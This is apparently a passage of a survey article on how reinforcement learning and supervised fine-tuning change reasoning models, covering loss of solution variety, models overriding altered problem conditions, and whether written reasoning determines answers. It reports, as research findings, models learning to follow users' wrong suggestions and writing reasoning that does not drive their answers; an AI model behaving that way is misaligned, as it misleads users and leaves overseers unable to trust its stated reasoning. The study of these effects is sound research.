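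This favours the selection view, but only weakly. The model's first-try accuracy rose by 3.3 points, which left little improvement to explain. The earliest checkpoint already had 200 steps of reinforcement learning, so the study could have missed a change at the very start. Detecting a wrong sum is also a much narrower ability than finding a strategy.

In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) report a much larger improvement from using GRPO to teach three small instruction-tuned models to play tic-tac-toe. Before training, the models found the best move at most 8% of the time, even when the researchers enforced the correct answer format. After training, they found it between 27% and 76% of the time, depending on the model and the set-up. In the model they examined most closely, training made the stage of the game a more prominent internal feature, while tactical features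 such as the need to block an opponent remained weak. They conclude that training changed which information about the game was dominant, without adding or removing any.

Their results also show that a probe can reveal little about a model's decisions. A probe could perfectly distinguish legal boards from ones that no game could produce, yet the models played ordinary moves on both. A model can therefore represent a fact without using it. Training could make a model much better at a task by teaching it to use information it already represents, and a probe that only checks for that information would detect no change.

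## Why trained models lose variety, and whether they must

Many of the trained models described so far solve fewer problems than the models they came from when both are given enough attempts. Rewarding correct answers doesn't inherently cause this loss, since the ideal selection that Wu and colleagues worked out would keep every method that works. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning or the SFT before it is mainly responsible.

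### How a small lead grows

Suppose a problem has two valid methods, algebra and geometry, which both always lead to the right answer. Before training, a model uses algebra in 12% of its attempts and geometry in 10%, and it fails in the other 78%. The model has an internal score for each of these outcomes, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. An update then works as follows:

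1. Out of 100 attempts, 12 use algebra and 10 use geometry on average, so the average reward is 0.22.
2. Every correct attempt gets the same advantage, 1 − 0.22 = 0.78. (GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the update but not the balance between the methods.)
3. Each attempt raises the score of the method it used. Algebra's score rises by 12 × 0.78 = 9.36 units, and geometry's by 10 × 0.78 = 7.8.
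4. Algebra's lead has grown, so the next 100 attempts contain more algebra relative to geometry.

Repeating this in small steps gives:

| Success rate | Algebra | Geometry | Algebra attempts per geometry attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% | 1.2 |
| 50.0% | 28.4% | 21.6% | 1.3 |
| 94.5% | 63.0% | 31.5% | 2.0 |
| 98.8% | 74.1% | 24.7% | 3.0 |

Geometry becomes more common at first, as the failures disappear, but then declines even though it never gives a wrong answer. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses a simplified model to study how the starting point affects reinforcement learning, and calls this kind of process "rich-get-richer dynamics".

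Chance also affects real training. A group of eight attempts contains no geometry 43% of the time and no algebra 36% of the time, so geometry could get ahead early by luck, and the same process would then favour it. Small differences in reliability also matter. If algebra succeeded 95% of the time and geometry 90%, geometry's average reward would fall below the model's overall average once the overall success rate passed 90%, and the updates would start to discourage it.

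Losing geometry does not hurt the model's performance on this problem. But the same parameters also affect which methods the model chooses on other problems, including some that can be solved only with geometry, and on those the loss can lower pass@k.

Researchers track this narrowing with entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible tokens. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit. A split of 90% to 10% gives 0.47 bits, and 99% to 1% gives 0.08. Entropy collapse is a fall in the average entropy to nearly zero while training is still going on. The attempts in a group then become near copies that succeed or fail together, so every advantage is zero and the model stops learning. Low entropy is harmless in the middle of a calculation, where only one token is right,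 but it is a problem where several continuations would have worked.

### Habits that spread alongside correct answers

A habit can also spread without helping the model at all, if it tends to occur in the attempts that earn rewards. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average level of a trait. For a trait that one can read off a response, the equation reduces to

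change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is the amount of the trait in a response, ω is the response's new probability divided by its old one, and Cov is the covariance. The covariance is positive if responses with more of the trait tend to gain probability. In the example above, let s be 1 for algebra and 0 for everything else. Between the first two rows of the table, algebra becomes 2.37 times as probable, so the covariance is 0.12 × 2.37 − 0.12, or about 0.164, which matches the rise from 12% to 28.4%.

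The equation is true by definition, so it can't show why some responses gained probability. Researchers can still use it to estimate the change in a trait from responses they have already collected. Soubki and colleagues tried this on a small instruction-tuned model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on correctness. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test, and the estimates closely matched the measured change. Presumably, following suggestions at first earned more reward than the model's own arithmetic did.

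*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), from Apollo Research with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for separately measuring how each training pressure affects a trait. The paper is mainly about misaligned behaviour, but the same question of cause applies to reasoning habits. A model might write "Wait" more often because checking its work earns rewards, or because the word occurs in long solutions that succeed for other reasons. Variety could likewise decline because the favoured methods really are better, or only because they gained an early lead.

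### Forks in the training examples

In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the narrowing starts with the examples used for fine-tuning. A worked solution normally shows one successful path without explaining why its writer chose it. The researchers call a choice a "fork in the road" if several continuations would be reasonable and the preceding text doesn't show which to take. A model that imitates many of these choices may learn to base them on irrelevant details.

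They tested this with arithmetic problems in which two chains of variables start from the same number. For example, n = 10 might start one chain with m = n + 12 and k = m + 3, and another with l = n + 19 and j = l + 17. If the question asks for j, working forwards from n requires choosing between m and l at the first step, but working backwards from j requires no choice because each variable depends on at most one other.

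The researchers fine-tuned two small models, with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, on 6,400 such problems. With backward solutions, both models quickly reached and maintained almost perfect pass@k for every k. With forward solutions, pass@1 kept improving, but pass@k for larger k rose and then fell. By the end, the model assigned high probability to its first step even when that step was on the wrong chain.

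Misplaced confidence can lower pass@k while raising pass@1. A model that picks at random between two chains, one of them right, has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@8 of 99.6%. A model that gives one chain 99% probability on every problem, but favors the right chain on only 60% of problems, has a higher pass@1 of about 60% but a pass@8 of only about 63%.

Backward solutions lack the fork, but they also differ from forward ones in other ways, so Nguyen and colleagues also tried forward solutions that began by listing the variables the target depends on and naming the right chain. Coverage no longer fell, and after 16 passes through the data both models solved nearly every test problem within 32 attempts. This control is useful but imperfect because the model also does the searching in the added line, which makes the task easier.

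They then applied GRPO to models that had been through one pass of SFT on either forward or backward solutions. Coverage shrank only in the models trained on forward solutions. Reinforcement learning can therefore narrow a model further, but in this task it did so only when the model's attempts contained a fork.

A more realistic experiment used grade-school mathematics, with half the solutions in ordinary language and half in Python code. In one version, each problem had only one kind of solution. Coverage at large k rose and then fell sharply, as the model concentrated its probability on either words or code for each problem. In the other version, every problem had both kinds of solution, and coverage fell only slightly. The overall mixture was the same, so the difference came from whether the training data included more than one approach to the same problem.

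### Counting different solutions

Pass@k counts solved problems, so it can't detect when a model still solves a problem but in fewer ways. Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, counted distinct solutions. They collected 256 responses per problem from publicly released models, separated the correct ones from the wrong ones, and grouped those that shared many short strings of characters, counting each group as one solution. The table gives the average number of distinct correct and wrong solutions per problem. The mathematics models have 1.5 billion parameters and the programming models have 7 billion.

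| Test and kind of solution | Base model | After reinforcement learning | After SFT | After SFT, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, correct | 4.4 | 3.3 | 22.2 | 22.5 |
| AIME 2025, correct | 4.4 | 2.3 | 14.4 | 7.0 |
| AMC 2023, correct | 15.1 | 8.0 | 26.4 | 16.8 |
| HumanEval (programming), correct | 23.6 | 5.8 | 48.9 | 26.6 |
| AIME 2024, wrong | 88.2 | 46.1 | 82.2 | 22.6 |
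| AIME 2025, wrong | 97.1 | 41.1 | 67.2 | 16.5 |
| AMC 2023, wrong | 52.3 | 21.0 | 36.1 | 7.6 |
| HumanEval (programming), wrong | 54.4 | 4.6 | 8.4 | 3.5 |

Reinforcement learning removed many kinds of wrong solutions, but in all but one case it also reduced the number of distinct correct ones. SFT, which here means imitating a strong teacher's reasoning, added correct solutions. Matsutani and colleagues think this is why developers get good results from SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

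Some of these changes follow from accuracy alone. A model that makes fewer mistakes will usually make fewer kinds of mistake, and one that gives more correct answers has more chances to vary them. The drop in distinct correct solutions after reinforcement learning is harder to explain this way, because training normally increases the number of correct attempts. But the method for grouping solutions compares their wording, so it may count two responses as different even when they use the same mathematical idea.

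The researchers also sorted every sentence into one of 2,000 clusters by meaning and represented each response as a path between clusters. When they ranked the clusters by how often responses visited them, the frequencies fell roughly exponentially. Reinforcement learning made this decline about 2.5 times as steep, while SFT made it about a third as steep. For example, if visits halved every ten places in the base model's ranking, they would halve about every four places after reinforcement learning and every thirty after SFT. The reinforcement-trained models therefore relied more heavily on a few kinds of step.

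### Reinforcement learning without SFT

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that sharpening appears only when reinforcement learning follows SFT. The experiments applied different kinds of training to checkpoints saved while pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens. At the 4-billion-token checkpoint, reinforcement learning without SFT first raised pass@1 on grade-school problems from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@32 also rose considerably. These gains come from the runs that worked, and some runs from the earliest checkpoints did not improve at all.

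When SFT came first, it produced most of the increase in pass@32, and reinforcement learning then lowered the score slightly. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* suggests that reinforcement learning mostly refined what the model had learned, because the model had already seen solutions to the same questions during SFT, while a model that hadn't seen them had to find its own.

Part of the improvement from direct reinforcement learning may be due to formatting. The reward also depended on the answer's format, and the researchers put eight worked examples in the prompt because the pretraining checkpoints couldn't reliably follow instructions. Direct reinforcement learning was less effective on harder, competition-style problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to the pretraining data increased the gains on these problems much more than quadrupling the model's size did.

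*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) also finds that the loss of variety depends on the rest of the training pipeline. A model trained by reinforcement learning alone kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average over 15 tasks, measured by how much its outputs differed in meaning. Of two other models that went through SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, one lost most of its variety in SFT and the other in preference tuning. Yet on grade-school mathematics, the second model's reinforcement learning stage removed diversity equal to 37% of the base model's. An average over many tasks can therefore hide a large loss on tasks where an automatic check rewards one correct answer.

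### SFT on one good move

Researchers can use board games to check whether a model has to lose variety as it becomes more accurate. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi, 2026) uses tic-tac-toe and three variants, for which a program can list every best move. If three moves are equally good, a model can be perfectly accurate whether it chooses among them at random, with an entropy of 1.58 bits, or always plays the same one, with an entropy of zero.

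The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on one best move for each board position. Accuracy improved, but entropy fell by more than the improvement required, often before accuracy was high. When the examples included written reasoning, the model became almost deterministic. Training on every best move for each position preserved much more variety. The resulting model was often less accurate when it had to answer immediately, but with written reasoning it was about as accurate on familiar positions as the model trained on only one best move.

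Written reasoning reduced variety even without fine-tuning. In 21 of 24 comparisons across games, models and sets of positions, moves varied less with reasoning than without it. In the other three, they hardly varied either way. For the original model, reasoning clearly improved accuracy only in ordinary tic-tac-toe. Sha and colleagues suggest that the model starts with a slight preference for one move and strengthens it as it writes reasons for that move. The study included no reinforcement learning, so it shows that models can lose variety without rewards.

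### Why the results seem to conflict

Whether reinforcement learning appears to widen or narrow a model depends partly on the starting point. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, direct reinforcement learning and SFT followed by reinforcement learning reached about the same pass@32 from most checkpoints. Direct reinforcement learning started from a weak checkpoint, so its gains counted as expansion. In the other case, SFT had already made most of the improvement, so the reinforcement learning that followed counted as sharpening.

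But sharpening can't require SFT, because Yue and colleagues found crossing pass@k curves in models trained by reinforcement learning directly from base models. Testing with at most 32 attempts would miss many of these crossings. Those base models had also finished pretraining and may have been trained on many worked solutions by then, while most of the checkpoints in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* were from much earlier in pretraining.

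The term "SFT" also covers training on very different kinds of data. Matsutani and colleagues studied models that had learned from a strong teacher's long solutions, which could introduce new methods. In the experiments on forks and board games, models repeatedly saw one solution or move for each problem. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* tested this difference directly by fine-tuning on all the available solutions to each problem, about 23 on average, instead of one. With all the solutions, SFT alone beat direct reinforcement learning on pass@8 and pass@32. Adding reinforcement learning afterwards gave the best pass@1 but not the best coverage, so it still increased reliability at the expense of breadth, even after SFT on varied examples.

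These results are consistent with both SFT and reinforcement learning being able to narrow a model by repeatedly strengthening one option where others would also work. SFT does this when its examples contain only one option, and reinforcement learning does it once one option is more likely than the others. To measure how much each contributes, researchers would need to separately vary the number of solutions in the SFT data, the starting checkpoint and the length of reinforcement learning, with enough attempts per problem to see where the curves cross.

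### What it costs to keep variety

Developers could change the reward by using pass@k training, which rewards a set of k attempts if at least one is correct. A risky attempt then does no harm if another succeeds. In the example with two chains of variables, ordinary rewards favour the confident model, which is right 60% of the time, over the undecided model, which is right 50% of the time. With sets of eight attempts, the undecided model earns the reward 99.6% of the time, compared with 63% for the confident model.

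Training for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, weakens the incentive to be right the first time. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. For k = 8, this factor is about 6.9 when the model succeeds 2% of the time, but only 0.06 when it succeeds half the time. Training would therefore concentrate on problems the model rarely solves and do little to turn a 50% success rate into 90%. This could help someone who can check many answers automatically, but it would hurt a user who wants one dependable answer.

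Other remedies change how developers combine SFT with reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* tests a method that applies the average of an SFT update and a reinforcement learning update at each step. Among the methods that used one solution per problem, it had the highest pass@32 at every checkpoint. It also preserved the model's performance on tests outside mathematics, which fell by 5 to 8 percentage points with the methods that had a separate SFT stage. But its pass@1 was lower than that of either direct reinforcement learning or SFT.

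Providing several solutions per problem also helps, but developers have to pay people or run a stronger model to write them. The mixed decoder described earlier avoids retraining, but it must run two models at every token.

Nguyen and colleagues tried a cheaper method that changes only the start of each response. For every attempt, they chose the opening token at random from the model's eight most probable ones and let the model continue normally. The table compares this with raising the temperature to 1.3, for the 0.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems:

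| Passes through the SFT data | Varied openings: pass@1 / pass@8 / pass@64 | Higher temperature: pass@1 / pass@8 / pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% / 73% / 92% | 25% / 62% / 88% |
| 2 | 38% / 74% / 93% | 31% / 68% / 91% |
| 4 | 42% / 75% / 92% | 40% / 74% / 93% |
| 8 | 42% / 73% / 91% | 41% / 72% / 90% |

Varied openings were clearly better early in training, but the two methods were about equal by the end, when coverage under ordinary sampling had fallen. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the opening token is the best place to recover the lost variety. It is better evidence for another of the paper's conclusions, that training had suppressed the alternative solutions without erasing them. With varied openings, pass@64 stayed above 90% throughout, so the model could still produce those solutions when something steered it away from its usual approach.

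## When reasoning models override the conditions they are given

A model that has kept a wide variety of methods may still apply them to the wrong problem. Jang and colleagues tested for this rigidity by altering familiar problems.

In one example, Jang and colleagues altered Fibonacci's puzzle about breeding rabbits by making the rabbits "permanently infertile". In the original, each pair produces a new pair every month from its second month on, so the number of pairs grows as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8... In the altered version, no young are born, so the number of pairs never changes. A model without extended reasoning gave this answer. A reasoning model identified the condition but rejected its literal meaning as trivial, changed "permanently" to "temporarily" and reverted to the Fibonacci sequence.

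In another example, the prompt stated that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model treated this statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway.

### How the test works

The test set, ReasoningTrap, has 164 problems. For the mathematics part, a language model wrote five altered versions of each of 90 AIME problems and 130 of the hardest MATH500 problems. A second model and a human reviewer removed versions that were contradictory, unsolvable or too close to the original, which left 34 AIME and 50 MATH500 problems. The other 80 problems are based on ten well-known puzzles, usually altered to make the answer obvious. In one, the task is to measure 3 gallons of water with a set of jugs that includes a 3-gallon jug.

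A model that gives a wrong answer may have misread the condition, or it may have understood the condition and then abandoned it. To separate these cases, a judge model reads the first 15 paragraphs of each attempt and decides whether they reflect the condition. The main score, p-pass@1, counts only the attempts that do:

p-pass@1 = correct attempts that took in the condition / all attempts that took in the condition

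If 12 of 16 attempts take in the condition and 6 of those 12 are correct, p-pass@1 is 50%. If the other four attempts are wrong, plain accuracy is 37.5%.

The contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs in a model's reasoning that a program scores as closer in meaning to a solution of the original problem than to a solution of the altered one. Accuracy hardly changed until the ratio reached about 40%, then fell sharply. In attempts that ended in a wrong answer, contamination tended to increase as the reasoning went on. The measure is rough, since a paragraph that mentions the original solution only to reject it may also count as contaminated.

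Jang and colleagues describe three types of failure:

- **Interpretation overload:** the model keeps rereading the question in different ways and drifts away from the plain meaning, as with the rabbits.
- **Input distrust:** the model assumes that the question contains a typo or a translation error, as with the Tower of Hanoi.
- **Partial instruction attention:** the model follows only some of the instructions, usually the last or most prominent ones.

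### Results with and without extended reasoning

Jang and colleagues compared seven groups of models, most of them from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores describe an earlier generation. The table shows six comparisons on the altered puzzles:

| Without → with extended reasoning | p-pass@1 | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 74.3% → 38.3% | 67.7% → 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off → on | 74.2% → 38.5% | 64.5% → 38.0% |
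| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 80.0% → 65.9% | 73.3% → 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off → on | 70.1% → 69.4% | 65.9% → 65.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 → DeepSeek R1 | 66.2% → 51.7% | 54.0% → 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → QwQ-32B | 40.9% → 39.1% | 30.2% → 38.4% |

Thinking roughly halved the scores of both Qwen3 models but barely changed Gemini's, so extended reasoning doesn't always cause the effect. QwQ-32B was more accurate overall than its counterpart because it recognized the condition in 98% of attempts, compared with 73%. A similar difference explains why R1 looks much worse than V3 on p-pass@1 but only slightly worse on plain accuracy. The p-pass@1 metric excludes attempts that missed the condition, so it isolates rigidity but hides any improvement in understanding the question.

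The results on altered mathematics problems were less consistent. Turning thinking on lowered Qwen3-235B's p-pass@1 on the AIME set from 46.2% to 24.1% but hardly changed Claude's (57.8% and 57.0%). On the MATH500 set, the reasoning model o3-mini scored 49.6%, higher than ChatGPT-4o's 42.9%.

### Whether less reasoning helps

Jang and colleagues also cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning short by inserting a sentence that made it answer at once. A limit of 2,000 tokens raised p-pass@1 from 33.3% to 53.7% on the altered AIME problems but lowered it from 75.4% to 31.1% on the original ones. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, the scores were 39.8% on the altered problems and 57.6% on the originals. The alterations often make a problem easier, so a short response may be enough, and further reasoning gives the model more opportunities to make mistakes. But a user can't choose the right limit without already knowing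 which kind of problem the model has been given.

Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its p-pass@1 on the altered MATH500 problems from 39.1% to 53.5%. The main comparison also lists 39.1% for o4-mini, the same as its low-effort score, so it probably understates what the model could do.

Results from other studies also differ on whether longer reasoning helps. *DNR Bench* (Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models wrote up to 70 times as many tokens as necessary and often failed at tasks that GPT-4o handled. Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, found that models checked too little by default when doing arithmetic in an unusual number base. In base 7, for example, 6 + 3 is written 12, but the familiar answer is 9. Opening words such as "Okay" led to more backtracking and improved performance by up to 60%. More reasoning can thus help a model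 avoid the familiar answer if the model uses the extra steps to check the unusual rule.

### Whether reinforcement learning causes the effect

The dataset page for *ReasoningTrap* attributes the failures to "RL-tuned" models, and the paper suggests that current reinforcement learning may make rigidity worse. The comparisons can't establish this because every model the paper calls "base" is either an instruction-tuned model or the same reasoning model with thinking turned off, not a base model in the strict sense.

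Qwen3-32B has the same parameters whether extended reasoning is on or off, so its drop from 74.3% to 38.3% comes from turning it on rather than from different training. Reinforcement learning may have shaped how the model reasons in that mode, but supervised fine-tuning may have too. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not determine which parts of reinforcement learning are responsible.

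The paper also compares Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with five 7-billion-parameter models trained by different kinds of reinforcement learning. On the altered AIME problems, the instruction-tuned model had a p-pass@1 of 63.0%, and the other five scored between 47.5% and 59.2%. On the altered MATH500 problems, one of the five did slightly better than the instruction-tuned model. The largest drop in this part of the study, from 58.4% to 33.3%, came from ThinkPRM-14B. The paper lists it among the reinforcement-trained models but describes it as fine-tuned from a model distilled from R1. ThinkPRM is also an odd choice for a test of problem-solving, because it is meant to check other models' solutions.

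Research on instruction following suggests that this kind of failure can occur without reinforcement learning. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2026) reports that models often followed instructions less well both after imitating long chains of thought and after reinforcement learning, especially when their responses were longer. *When Thinking Fails* tested more than 20 models and found that just asking for step-by-step reasoning made them less likely to obey instructions. Many of these instructions set rules for the response, such as its format, so models may break them for different reasons than they override a condition in a problem.

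Researchers could test the role of reinforcement learning by running ReasoningTrap on checkpoints of one model taken after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with the same prompt and length limit each time.

### When suspecting a mistake is reasonable

If most near-copies of a famous problem contain accidental changes, a model that answers the famous version will give most users what they wanted. A wrong number could be a copying error, but a statement that the problem is not the Tower of Hanoi is probably deliberate. When the intention is unclear, a model can answer the question as written and mention the possible error. If it silently changes the condition, a user who meant what they wrote gets a wrong answer.

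Telling the model that the question contains no typos helped somewhat. The best of three such hints raised Qwen3-32B's p-pass@1 from 33.3% to 45.3% on the altered AIME problems and from 34.6% to 46.9% on the altered MATH500 problems. That hint didn't lower the model's scores on the original problems. Jang and colleagues emphasise that the rigidity persisted, but the gain suggests that some failures came from doubt about what the user meant.

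Some of the test's own questions justify suspicion. Of the six altered mathematics problems that the paper prints as samples, three have faulty solutions:

- One asks for every real x such that (x² + 2x + 1) / (x² − 1) = 2, given that x is not 1. The answer key lists 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so the only solution is 3.
- Another assigns the numbers 1 to 9 to the letters a to i, with a to f consecutive, and asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def) / (ghi). The printed solution reaches 1/36, but (2 × 3 × 5 − 1 × 4 × 6) / (7 × 8 × 9) is 1/84, which is smaller.
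- The third asks for the least value of a + b when b must be greater than 1. There is no least value, because b can always be a little closer to 1.

A program graded the mathematics answers by exact matching, so a model that correctly rejected x = −1 would be marked wrong. Six samples are too few to tell how common such errors are among the 84 mathematics problems, but the errors in them make the mathematics scores less reliable. The printed puzzle samples have no comparable errors, so the large drops on puzzles are better evidence of rigidity.

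### The Einstellung effect and clinical reasoning

Psychologists have long studied a similar failure in people, the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar method keeps someone from finding a better one. In Abraham Luchins's 1942 experiments, many people who had learned a three-jar method for measuring out water kept using it on problems with a much simpler solution. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (2023), which predates the first reasoning models, applied the idea to language models using puzzles from the quiz show *Only Connect*. The similarity in behaviour doesn't show that people and language models fail for the same reason.

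In medicine, a habit that works for typical patients can be dangerous for an unusual one. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek et al., 2025) introduces 100 multiple-choice questions in which a familiar cue points to the wrong answer. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which often suggests bleeding in the brain, but the question also states that the patient has no brain. Five physicians averaged 66%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 52%, DeepSeek-V3 50% and o1 48%.

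R1 and V3 share a base model, so their similar scores don't suggest that R1's reasoning training made it more rigid on these questions. Newer models have done better. *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara et al., 2026) reports that strong reasoning models matched physicians on the same test. On the questions physicians most often missed, the top five models answered 55% to 70% correctly with high confidence. Kim and colleagues had made the questions public, so some of the newer models may have seen them during training.

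A larger medical test found that models often stuck to the original diagnosis. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, built 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions covering 49 diseases. The second description in each pair replaces the key evidence so that the correct diagnosis changes. The researchers then measured the bias trap rate:

bias trap rate = pairs where the model gives the first diagnosis for both cases / pairs where it gets the first case right

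where the pairs counted in the numerator are also ones in which the first answer was right. The rate was 51.9% for GPT-5, 60.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 43.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 44.9% for QwQ-32B. GPT-5 correctly diagnosed 54.3% of the first cases. In those pairs, it diagnosed the second case correctly about 29% of the time, repeated the first diagnosis 52% of the time and gave some other wrong answer in the rest.

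The researchers chose cases in which two diagnoses were almost equally likely, so the first diagnosis may have remained plausible in some altered cases. Physicians did, however, approve 96% of the 1,500 pairs they reviewed. In more than 35% of GPT-5's errors, its reasoning never mentioned the key evidence. These errors look more like failing to notice a condition than deciding to override it. *MedEinst* argues that stronger models have stronger habits, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one of the lowest rates. The study didn't compare the same models with thinking on and off, so it can't show whether extended reasoning made the problem worse.

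### Altered riddles and everyday questions

Models released in 2026 also fall back on familiar answers. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 riddles and on versions with the trick removed. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

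The nine models averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the versions altered to remove the trick. Looking for a trick caused 90.8% of their mistakes on the altered versions. All nine did worse on these, though Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop was the smallest. When given the first 40% of the text, the models also completed some real riddles almost word for word. The better they remembered a riddle, the more likely they were to solve it and the less likely they were to solve its altered version. Fascendini and colleagues accept that expecting a trick may be statistically reasonable, because most riddles have one, but they argue that the models didn't check whether the question in front of them did.

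A hundred people showed the opposite pattern, scoring 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. The researchers discarded answers from people who already knew the riddle, but these were only 8 of 600, so most participants had no remembered answer to resist. People who know the original riddles would be a fairer comparison.

No model in this experiment used a thinking mode, so long written reasoning can't explain the errors. The result doesn't rule out an effect of reinforcement learning, since turning off thinking doesn't undo a model's training. It also doesn't show whether thinking would have helped these models or made them worse, as it did with Qwen3-32B.

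In early 2026, a question spread online about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the question leaves this condition unstated. The person who first posted it tried four chatbots, and all of them recommended walking, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). *BrainBench* (2026) reports average accuracy of 40% on questions with similar unstated physical constraints.

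*The Model Says Walk* (2026) measured how strongly seven models preferred walking or driving when they had to answer immediately. Six preferred walking in every wording of the question, by factors of about 9 to about a million. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving by a factor of about 11. All seven gave driving a higher probability when the car had to be there than in a similar question about a coffee shop, but in six of them the short distance outweighed this need. A model can therefore take account of a condition and still give too much weight to a familiar cue.

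### When familiar knowledge does not take over

Models don't always return to what they have memorised. *MemoReason* (2026) changed the numbers and dates in factual documents but kept the familiar names, then tested four models with questions about them. Averaged over questions, only about 2% to 3% of wrong answers repeated the original fact. This average is lower because questions that a model never got wrong counted as zero. Memory may also have affected the reasoning without determining the answer.

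In contrast, *MatheMagic* (2025) changed the rules of arithmetic and showed models examples of the new rules. Models often gave the ordinary arithmetic answer, and weaker ones kept doing so even after many examples. The difference may arise because a model can handle a changed fact by using another value from the text, while a changed rule requires it to replace a practised method at every step.

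A model may also persist with a habit it formed during a single task. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave models three groups of interchangeable scheduling tools, only one of which worked reliably at a time. During the task, the reliable group changed without warning. When the newly reliable group had never worked before, GPT-5.5 failed to use it in 13% of turns, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 34% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 57%. GPT-5.5 did better partly because it often called several groups at once.

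The models in this test had to infer the change from failed calls, which is harder than following a stated condition. Ye then told them to reuse the last tool that had worked and to switch groups after a failure. Across all shifts to a new group, the share of turns in which the model never called the reliable tools fell from 18% to zero for GPT-5.5 and from 36% to zero for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It fell only from 61% to 52% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and it rose from 34% to 44% for MiMo-V2.5.

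## Whether the written reasoning determines the answer

Even a model that follows every condition in a problem may write reasoning that has no effect on its answer. Two studies appear to disagree about how reinforcement learning affects this kind of rigidity. Basu and Chakraborty found that reinforcement-trained models depend heavily on their written steps to reach their answers. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) followed models through RLVR and found that the training did not generally increase the reasoning's effect on the answer.

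### Removing one step at a time

Basu and Chakraborty asked 16 models to think step by step about six kinds of task, including classifying film reviews as positive or negative and solving grade-school mathematics problems. They treated each sentence of a response as a step. Then they showed the model the question again, together with its reasoning minus one step, and asked for the answer. Necessity is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer. In another test, the model saw the question and only one of the steps. Sufficiency is the share of steps that are enough, on their own, to recover the original answer. The overall score is

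necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

If removing either of two steps out of six changes the answer, and one of the six is enough by itself to produce it, the score is 2/6 × 5/6, or about 0.28. The second fraction is the share of steps that are not enough by themselves. On film reviews, o4-mini scored 0.883 × 0.984 = 0.869, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.001 × 0.018, or nearly zero.

| Model | Film reviews: necessity / sufficiency | Mathematics: necessity / sufficiency |
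|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3% / 1.6% | 87.5% / 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% / 44.3% | 91.3% / 5.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% / 60.7% | 28.4% / 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% / 91.4% | 4.8% / 88.7% |
| Grok-4 with reasoning | 1.4% / 96.8% | 15.7% / 83.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% / 98.2% | 8.8% / 80.3% |

Basu and Chakraborty also asked some of the models to answer directly, to see whether reasoning improved accuracy. They describe three modes:

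- **Genuine reasoning:** writing steps raises accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, and necessity is above 20%.
- **Scaffolding:** writing steps raises accuracy, but no particular step matters much. Kimi-K2.5 gained 94 points on mathematics with a necessity of about 1%.
- **Decoration:** the steps neither raise accuracy much nor affect the answer. Claude Opus on film reviews is an example.

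They conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is the strongest predictor of genuine reasoning in their sample.

### Problems with the comparison

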